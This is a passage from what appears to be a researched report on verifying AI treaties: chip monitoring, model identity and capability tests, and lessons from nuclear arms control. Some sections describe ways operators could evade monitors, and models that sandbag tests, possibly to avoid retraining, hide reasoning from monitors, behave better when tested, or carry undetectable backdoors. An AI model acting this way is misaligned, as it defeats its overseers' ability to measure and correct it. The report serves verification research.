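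Rival states could review an existing design or develop a new one together. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the processors might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, and placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

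Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. If an operator needed 20,000 sabotaged chips for the example run, inspectors would almost certainly pick at least one. But a thief who wants to copy a model out of a protected data centre may need only one sabotaged device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it. Sampling also works only if inspectors can recognise sabotage, which is doubtful for the altered silicon in Cankaya's example.

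Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect designing, making, certifying and installing such chips to take six to ten years. They are promoting a rival method, but the estimate seems reasonable for hardware that two hostile governments have to approve. Until then, the verifier would need another way to monitor the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist.

### Monitoring that operators could add to existing chips

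Cankaya's design is for those existing chips. Each side trusts only computers from its own country, and every important result must match on computers from different sides. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones with no electronics that process information. One example is a splitter, which is two glass fibres fused so that light from one enters both. Inspectors can examine such a part under a microscope.

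One customer's request would pass through the system like this:

1. **Capture.** The request enters a monitored group of a few hundred chips through an optical cable. A splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap, which hashes the data without interpreting it.
2. **Commitment.** The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. On the way, they pass through the operator's equipment, which re-sends them with different timing so that the tap can't hide messages in the signal. The tap receives a copy of the re-sent signal and checks that the operator has not altered the hashes.
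3. **Storage.** The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the data, along with a list of what each part of it was.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way cable to a sealed room in the operator's data centre. The operator must supply the data behind them.
5. **Re-running.** The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group checks the data against the hash, re-runs the request, and tests whether the model and its use were allowed.
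6. **Verdict.** If all the groups agree, the verdict leaves the room. When there is no violation, it can consist of just the hashes that the verifier chose.

In step 5, a simple trusted computer can hand the heavy calculation to a fast AI chip that neither side trusts. The computer gives the chip the inputs but not the operator's recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip therefore can't copy the recorded answer and has to do the calculation.

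The verifier's response depends on what goes wrong. An operator who can't produce data that matches a hash has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the record may be false or there may have been a technical fault. If the groups of computers produce different results from each other, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

A malicious verifier could cause such disagreements on purpose to steal secrets, because whether a verdict comes out reveals one bit of information each time. Stealing the example model this way would take more than six trillion disagreements, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

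### Hidden signals and memory checks

The taps are useful only if all communication passes through them. An operator could try to get data past them by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks guards, filters and jamming could keep such signals below about a thousand bits per second, which is much easier than blocking them completely. At that speed, sending one set of adjustments for the example model would take about 200 years, so the chips couldn't join a large outside training run. They could still send around 30 tokens of text a second, enough to answer a few secret questions.

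The verifier can also check what the chips hold in memory. It fills the memory with random numbers, then asks for a random selection of them within a short deadline. An operator who kept a hidden model in part of the memory would have to store some of the numbers elsewhere. Fetching them from another server takes one to two microseconds, compared with around 0.1 microseconds from the server's own memory. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. The process takes tens of minutes for a few hundred chips, or hours if it includes the disks, and the chips can't do other work in the meantime.

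Nobody has yet shown that a device on a data centre's network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing. Published experiments with similar checks mostly placed the measuring device next to the memory.

### What engineers have built so far

Parts of this system exist, but nobody has built all of it. Stock exchanges and phone companies use network taps. Deutsche Börse has 60 devices in Frankfurt that copy and time-stamp trading traffic. These products are designed for networks whose owners cooperate.

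The engineering company Amodo Design is adapting taps for AI verification. It has compared types of tap for reliability, delay and loss of light, and is studying whether splitters work at the speeds of the fast links between AI servers. Taps on those links would make training much easier to monitor. Amodo has also begun memory-wiping experiments, which Cankaya describes as early-stage.

Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, which removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. It runs on a programmable switch, but a treaty would probably require a simpler device with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. Another team's prototype, TrustGuard, blocks a processor's output until a small trusted device has checked the calculations behind it. That device's description is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for experts to verify thoroughly. However, TrustGuard uses one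 trusted device, and Cankaya's sealed room requires several, each designed without assuming that the others are trustworthy.

Cankaya wants the finished system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The design does not yet specify how to install the taps securely or how to power them.

Readers of the draft worried most about false alarms. The sealed room would rely on AI inspectors to decide whether a customer's use of a model was forbidden, and these inspectors make mistakes. One reader argued that a cheater could wait until the verifier had learned to ignore alarms, and then wouldn't need to avoid detection. Cankaya agrees that the two sides need a procedure for tracing each alarm to a fault or to cheating, but hasn't worked one out. Checks with definite answers, such as whether the operator used an approved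 model, are less prone to false alarms.

### Choosing signatures after December 2026

All these systems depend on digital signatures to show which device sent a message. Anyone can check a signature with a public key that matches the device's secret key, so someone who could calculate the secret key from the public one could forge evidence.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

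Most attestation today uses elliptic-curve signatures, one of the older types that the new standards are meant to replace. Only the small group that knows the details can tell whether these are among the weakened algorithms, so it would be unwise to build a new verification system on them. Attestation is the most vulnerable, because an operator needs only a forged signature to fake compliance. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives the hashes over a guarded cable as the work happens and keeps its own copy, so an operator who learned to forge signatures a year later couldn't change those records.

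The announcement also shows that the companies a verifier would be checking are likely to find such weaknesses first. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws, and the companies chose to report them. Another operator might keep its discovery secret and use it.

Algorithms labelled post-quantum can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm it by running the code. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

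Replacing a signature algorithm that has become unsafe is difficult in monitoring hardware. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Chip guards take so long to develop that one with a fixed signature algorithm could have this problem before it reached a data centre. But an algorithm that the owner can update gives attackers another way in, which is why Cankaya wants taps that nobody can reprogram. The two sides could instead replace the whole tap when its algorithm becomes unsafe, which is practical for a box on a cable but not for a processor sealed in with an AI chip.

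A cautious design would have each device sign with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger has to break both. One could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security rests only on hash functions. Its signatures are large and slow to produce, but a tap could cover thousands of hashes with one signature. The verifier already relies on hash functions for every commitment, so SLH-DSA would add no new mathematical assumption. The same reasoning favours STARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that also rest on hash functions, although they are larger than other proofs.

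## What tests of a finished model can establish

A finished model also carries some evidence of how an operator made it, and a verifier can collect that evidence with much less equipment than proofs, attestations or network taps require. What the verifier can learn depends on whether it has the weights or can only query the model as a customer would.

| Property | With the weights | With answers only |
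| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Exact | Statistical, with false alarms |
| Size and architecture | Exact | One dimension, for some services |
| Descent from another model | Strong, if the verifier also has the ancestor | Possible with the ancestor's training data |
| Use of particular training data | Weak evidence that the model saw it | Usually weaker still |
| Capability | A lower bound, better if the verifier can train the model further | A lower bound |
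| Safe behaviour | Examples of bad behaviour, but no proof of its absence | The same |

### Identity

A verifier with the weights hashes them and compares the result with the hash that the operator committed to earlier.

Identifying a model by its answers is harder. Customers who buy AI through resellers already face this problem, since a reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights.

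Bruckner's own test relies on language models being bad at random choices. When asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100, each model gives some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Bruckner put ten requests of this kind to 165 models in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44, and measured how much the patterns differed. The test rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and accepted 7.3% of false ones, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal. At that rate, checking 1,000 honest services would produce about 73 false alarms. A cheaper version with about 120 one-word questions had an error rate of 10.6%.

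A verifier with its own copy of the declared model can do better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier generates many answers to the same prompt with its own copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability its copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts are spread evenly. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the operator can't easily pick them out and send them to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the service's answers directly with the declared model and counts how many are suspiciously improbable, so the verifier doesn't need to generate comparison answers. If the operator also reveals fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, Karvonen and colleagues can detect a version compressed to 4 bits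 per weight from two output tokens.

An operator can also use the wrong model for only some answers. If it does so for 5% of them, the difference in a test that compares averages is 20 times smaller, and detecting it takes roughly 400 times as many answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold AI services, warns that passing such a test does not certify that a service is faithful. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that a provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the name. A safety test from March may therefore be weak evidence about the service in June, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

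### Size, and the compute behind it

The weights also give the exact size of the model, and together with the code they show how many weights it uses for each token. Researchers without access to the weights have recovered only part of this information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of several OpenAI models, which is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. The width can be inferred from the scores a model gives to every possible next token, because the model calculates them from that list of numbers and they can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list. The method depends on features that providers can restrict, and the width alone does not give the model's size because the number of layers is still unknown.

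Size is only half of what a verifier needs to estimate training compute. The other half is the number of training tokens, which the weights do not record. In principle, the verifier could work backwards from the model's loss. A scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For the example model, with 400 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the loss comes to 1.81. Half as many tokens would raise it by only 0.017, or 0.9%. Better data or a better algorithm could easily have a larger effect than that, so a verifier who misjudged the operator's methods slightly could be wrong about the compute by a factor of two. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. Estimating compute from test scores is no easier, given how quickly the compute needed for a given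 score has been falling.

### Descent from another model

An operator could evade a compute limit by starting from an undeclared model and counting only the compute used to fine-tune it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this from the weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose order is arbitrary. A unit normally keeps its position during training, so a fine-tuned model's units still line up with those of the model it started from. For every unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two have the same position. It then calculates how likely this much alignment would be if the two models had started from separate random weights.

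Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2, and the test still linked it to Llama 2.

An operator can defeat this test by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers. A second test first aligns the two models' units. It still detected the relationship after such changes, and after Zhu and colleagues had retrained whole layers from scratch. The second test doesn't give an exact probability, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its output behaved much as a true probability would.

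Neither test covers distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their initial weights were independent, even if one model was trained on the other's outputs. The verifier also needs the ancestor's weights for comparison, and an operator who trained the ancestor in secret will not supply them.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that a developer can sometimes test whether another model descends from its own without seeing that model's weights. Like the data check by Choi and colleagues, the test relies on models memorizing their latest training text best. If the developer shuffled its training texts at random, and the other model has memorized the later ones better, that is strong evidence of descent. The test requires the developer's training data in its original order, and often a great deal of text from the suspect model.

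### Training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar texts that were not in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested strong versions of this method, which involve training many comparison models, on language models with up to about a billion weights. In realistic conditions, a text from the training data scored higher than a text from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

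Weak evidence about individual texts can add up when a verifier is testing for a whole data set. If a training text had a 60% chance of scoring higher than an unseen one, comparing 1,000 texts from a banned collection with 1,000 similar texts that were certainly not in the training data would show a difference about eight times the statistical error. Such a comparison group is hard to find. If the banned texts are older, more widely quoted or easier to predict, the test will show a difference that training did not cause.

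Proving that a model was not trained on a text is much harder. The model may have been trained on the text once and retained no measurable trace of it, or learned the same facts from another source. A verifier enforcing a data ban would therefore still need access to the training data.

### Loss as a capability limit

Governments care about data and compute mainly because of what they enable a model to do, so an agreement could limit capability directly. Pachocki would base part of such a limit on pretraining loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that he favors loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as ordinary tests do, and can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

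In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732 on the company's own code. If log-perplexity kept falling by 0.156 a year, as it has since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

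A shared limit on loss would require a common unit of measurement, which the companies don't have. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's loss per token will be 23% lower. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided that both models are tested on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared data set. It would have to stay secret, since a developer who trained on it would get a misleading result.

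Kaplan raised more basic objections in December, starting with reinforcement learning. The table uses losses published by OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic each had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

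Kaplan also argues that a developer can make a model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for low loss, and ordinary choices late in pretraining can raise it without weakening the final product. Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer had suppressed.

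Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as one part of a wider set of rules. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the cap. An operator who broke the agreement could then apply them all at once, leaving the verifier little time to react.

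### Anthropic's proposal

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The capability score uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues for placing models and tests on a common scale. A model's expected score on a test is

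expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model doesn't have to take every test to get a score, so evaluators can retire tests that have become too easy and add harder ones.

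This score is harder to fake than loss because a developer can lower it only by making its product worse or lying about it, and Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to catch the lie. But a model with a modest overall score could still be unusually good at virology, so an agreement about weapons would need separate tests for the relevant skills.

Auditors must also be able to test models that a company hasn't released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan therefore wants evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

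### What a capability threshold would need

The parties would first have to agree on tests that represent the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

Such trials are imprecise unless they are large. Suppose 50 people work with the model and 50 without it, and 40% of the first group succeed, compared with 20% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect is about 2 to 38 percentage points. If a treaty banned models with an effect above 15 points, this result could not establish whether the model was banned.

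Tests made of written questions are cheaper to enlarge. If the limit is a score of 60% and a model gets 57% on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 61%, so the model's true score may be over the limit. With the same score on 2,000 questions, the interval runs from 55% to 59%, which is below the limit. These intervals account only for chance in the verifier's choice of questions, and the questions may still be poor substitutes for real work.

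The questions must stay secret too. An operator who obtained them could train a model to fail them while leaving its other abilities intact. The verifier would want to guard them anyway, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

The largest source of error is often elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Better instructions, suitable software tools, a little extra training, and the longer reasoning and repeated attempts that Ord described can all raise a score. A model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, which is enough for a user who can recognise a correct answer. Even Kaplan's comparison of the two companies has this problem, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as customers get them.

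A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model designs a working cyberattack during a test, the operator cannot plausibly deny that it has the capability. If the model fails, it may still have the capability, and a more skilled tester or a method discovered later might reveal it. Tests can prove that a model breaks a capability limit much more firmly than they can prove that it complies. An agreement can allow for this by setting the test limit well below the level that worries governments, and by repeating the tests as methods for eliciting capabilities improve.

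### Models that underperform

A low score may also be deliberate. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both did so while scoring normally on harmless subjects. An operator could also train a model to do this. A model might also underperform without being instructed or trained to, if it inferred that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it.

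*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well auditors detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests of the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internal activity looked promising at first but also proved unreliable.

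Further training worked best. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the underperforming models consistently showed their full ability. However, some honest models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

That false alarm matters less to a verifier enforcing a capability limit. The limit concerns what the model can do, and the score after further training is a better estimate of that than the earlier score, whatever the reason for the earlier result. Training the example model on another billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs only about $3,300. But the verifier needs access to the weights and permission to change a copy of them. The experiment also used models that people had trained to underperform, and a more capable model that chose to underperform might resist the further training.

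### Safe behaviour

Safety is the hardest property to test, because governments want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, the rate of bad behaviour in similar situations is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Such a model could still misbehave up to 3,000 times a day if it performed 10 million tasks a day.

Real situations may also differ from the tests, and a model may detect the difference. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's misalignment scores for four recent models, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Its lower score may therefore partly reflect better behaviour during tests than in real use.

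Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues building frontier models. (Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.)

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
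3. It never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

Tests of a finished model mainly address the second claim. Checking the first requires the training records, and checking the third requires logs of the model's work. The fourth depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, and there are signs that their reasoning is becoming a less reliable record. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows when asked to.

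No current test can establish that a model has no hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. Access to the weights helps researchers find some backdoors, but they have no general method for finding them all. Inspecting the training data can't rule out hidden behaviour either, because Anthropic researchers found in October 2026 that data that passes safety screening can still produce a misaligned model.

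### Verifying the evaluation itself

A government that receives a test score from a rival also needs evidence that the score is genuine. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements: the right model took the test, the process was secure for both sides, and the test was effective.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used attestation to build a prototype, *Attestable Audits*, that addresses the first two. A trusted execution environment receives the operator's model and the verifier's questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the result to that model and that test. The operator doesn't see the questions, and the verifier doesn't see the weights. The researchers demonstrated the prototype by running standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

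The signed result does not show which model the operator uses afterwards, so an operator could submit a weak model for testing and run a strong one. To prevent this, the verifier has to match the hash of the tested weights with the one in the training transcript and in samples of the operator's inference. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could protect such a test from a determined state, so rivals might have to run it in a jointly guarded room.

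Secrecy also limits how good the test can be. A fixed list of questions is easy to run inside a protected computer and can produce a single number. Skilled testers, by contrast, read the answers, change their approach, give the model new tools and sometimes retrain it, and they learn a lot about the model in the process. An AI system could do some of this testing inside the protected computer and report only a score, but both governments would first have to trust that system.

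## What nuclear arms control shows about verification

Governments have checked compliance with limits on nuclear weapons for more than half a century. They have also signed a treaty that nobody could verify and broken off negotiations over how much inspectors would see. Some of this experience applies to AI, though each comparison needs testing.

### How the IAEA measures compliance

States that have renounced nuclear weapons promise to keep their nuclear material out of bombs. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, uses an amount and a deadline to check this promise. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines the amount, called the significant quantity, as roughly how much material someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive from, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The deadline depends on conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for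 a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. In that case, inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time conversion takes, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA may accept a longer delay in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

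To find out whether material is missing, inspectors check the operator's records and measurements and calculate

unexplained loss = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again each time.

Measurement error limits this method. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 8 kg, or one significant quantity, could go missing within the error. Fuel assemblies are easier to account for, because inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. An AI agreement would need both kinds of accounting, because inspectors can count chips like fuel assemblies but have to estimate computation, as they do with plutonium in bulk. Even the tightest estimate from power readings described earlier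 left 5.9% of a chip's capacity unaccounted for.

The IAEA used to concentrate on the nuclear material that states declared. Then it discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states. In 1993 it began reforms to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. These led to a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access. A compute agreement that covered only declared data centres would likewise miss activity at undeclared ones.

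### A significant quantity of chips

For AI, the counterpart would be the smallest group of hidden chips that could complete a forbidden training run before inspectors found it:

number of chips = forbidden compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × detection time)

With H100s at 40% utilisation, this gives the following numbers.

| Forbidden compute | Detection within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
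| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 chips | 320 | 80 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 chips | 32,000 | 8,000 |

The IAEA can set the amount of nuclear material inspectors must be able to detect separately from the deadline for detecting it. Eight kilograms of hidden plutonium are still eight kilograms a year later. For AI chips, the amount and the deadline depend on each other, because hidden chips keep computing until they are found. If inspectors take four times as long to find them, they have to look for groups a quarter of the size to hold total computation to the same limit.

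The numbers would also fall every year as training became more efficient. The IAEA bases its figures on knowledge of what it takes to build a bomb. Nobody has comparable evidence that a model becomes dangerous at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, so governments would have a much weaker basis for choosing a significant quantity of chips.

### Counting missiles under START

The START treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, each side counted the other's missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, then multiplied each count by an agreed number of warheads for that type of weapon, instead of counting the actual warheads. For missiles, that number was usually the most warheads the type had carried in a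 test.

The warhead counts were easy to check but inaccurate. In July 2009 the rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A compute agreement that treated every data centre as training at full speed all year would also overcount. This would do more economic harm than it did in arms control, because a company that used its chips only for inference would have to switch most of them off to comply, and would lose customers.

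New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting the actual number on each missile toward the limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, the host gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

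Inspecting only ten missiles a year was enough to make large violations risky. Suppose a state with 500 missiles wanted to exceed the limit by 10%, or 155 warheads. If it put one extra warhead on each of 155 missiles, and every missile was equally likely to be picked, inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one within a year. If it put three extra warheads on each of 52 missiles, the chance would fall to 67%. Seven missiles with one extra warhead each would probably escape notice, but they would hardly change the balance between two arsenals of that size. AI verifiers have to catch proportionally smaller violations, since 0.1% of a large operator's computation can be enough for a forbidden run.

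Each missile also had a unique identifier in a shared database, and each side had to tell the other when it moved one. A missile found away from its listed location was a violation in itself, so inspectors didn't have to show what anyone meant to do with it. A chip registry could work the same way.

New START's rules for mobile missiles were looser than START I's, partly because the United States had a reliable count of the missiles after 15 years of inspections. Inspectors of AI development would start without a similar inspection record.

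New START expired on February 5, 2026, despite good verification. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported in late September that the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty left and had not begun talks on a new one.

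### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Counting covered objects doesn't prove that they are warheads. An agreement to dismantle warheads would need that proof, because a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. The radiation from a warhead can identify it, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets about its design. American laboratories therefore built information barriers, which take the measurement and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

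Brookhaven National Laboratory's version, CIVET, combined hardware and software barriers with strict procedures. The US energy and defence departments used it in exercises on real warheads and components, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. For START III, a treaty the United States and Russia planned but never concluded, Sandia National Laboratories built a related device, TRADS, and tested it at the Pantex weapons plant in 1999 (Seager 2007, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*).

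Sandia's next device, TRIS, measures the gamma rays from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and stores the result as a template. It then compares other objects with the template and reports whether they match.

Decades of work on nuclear verification produced only very simple devices, because both sides have to trust them. The host must be sure that no secret gets out, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the device to approve a fake. Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, calls this the crux of the problem. Every extra component is another place to hide a leak or a trick, so both sides want as few as possible. Even the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) was too complicated in places. Weber, Strother and colleagues, in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, report that the first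 version had its signal analyser outside the protected case, and that one of its chips held data that inspectors could not authenticate as software.

An AI information barrier would have to do far more than match a radiation pattern, since it would re-run parts of a training run on modern chips. The nuclear experience is a reason to doubt short timetables for building one, but it may exaggerate the difficulty. An operator can commit to digital data with a hash, which has no equivalent for plutonium. The warhead devices were also developed without a treaty that required them, and engineers might have got further with a firm deadline and two governments as customers.

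### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal inspection process. If one state suspects another of violating it, the two are supposed to consult and cooperate. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the convention, and that defectors revealed the programme.

This case shows that a ban alone may not restrain a major power, but not that inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Later negotiations to add verification failed partly over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls.

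Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors have to look more closely when a weapon is harder to tell from its civilian counterpart, and a close look reveals more sensitive information when armed forces and industry use the technology more widely. Biotechnology presents both problems, while missile silos present neither. A large AI data centre is almost as visible as a silo, but its work is as hard to identify as a fermenter's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) notes that, without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

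### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this conflict to explain why states keep paying for arms races that they could avoid by negotiating. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps an agreement without inspections only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

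Here λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for restraint. G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught, and k is the cost of arming.

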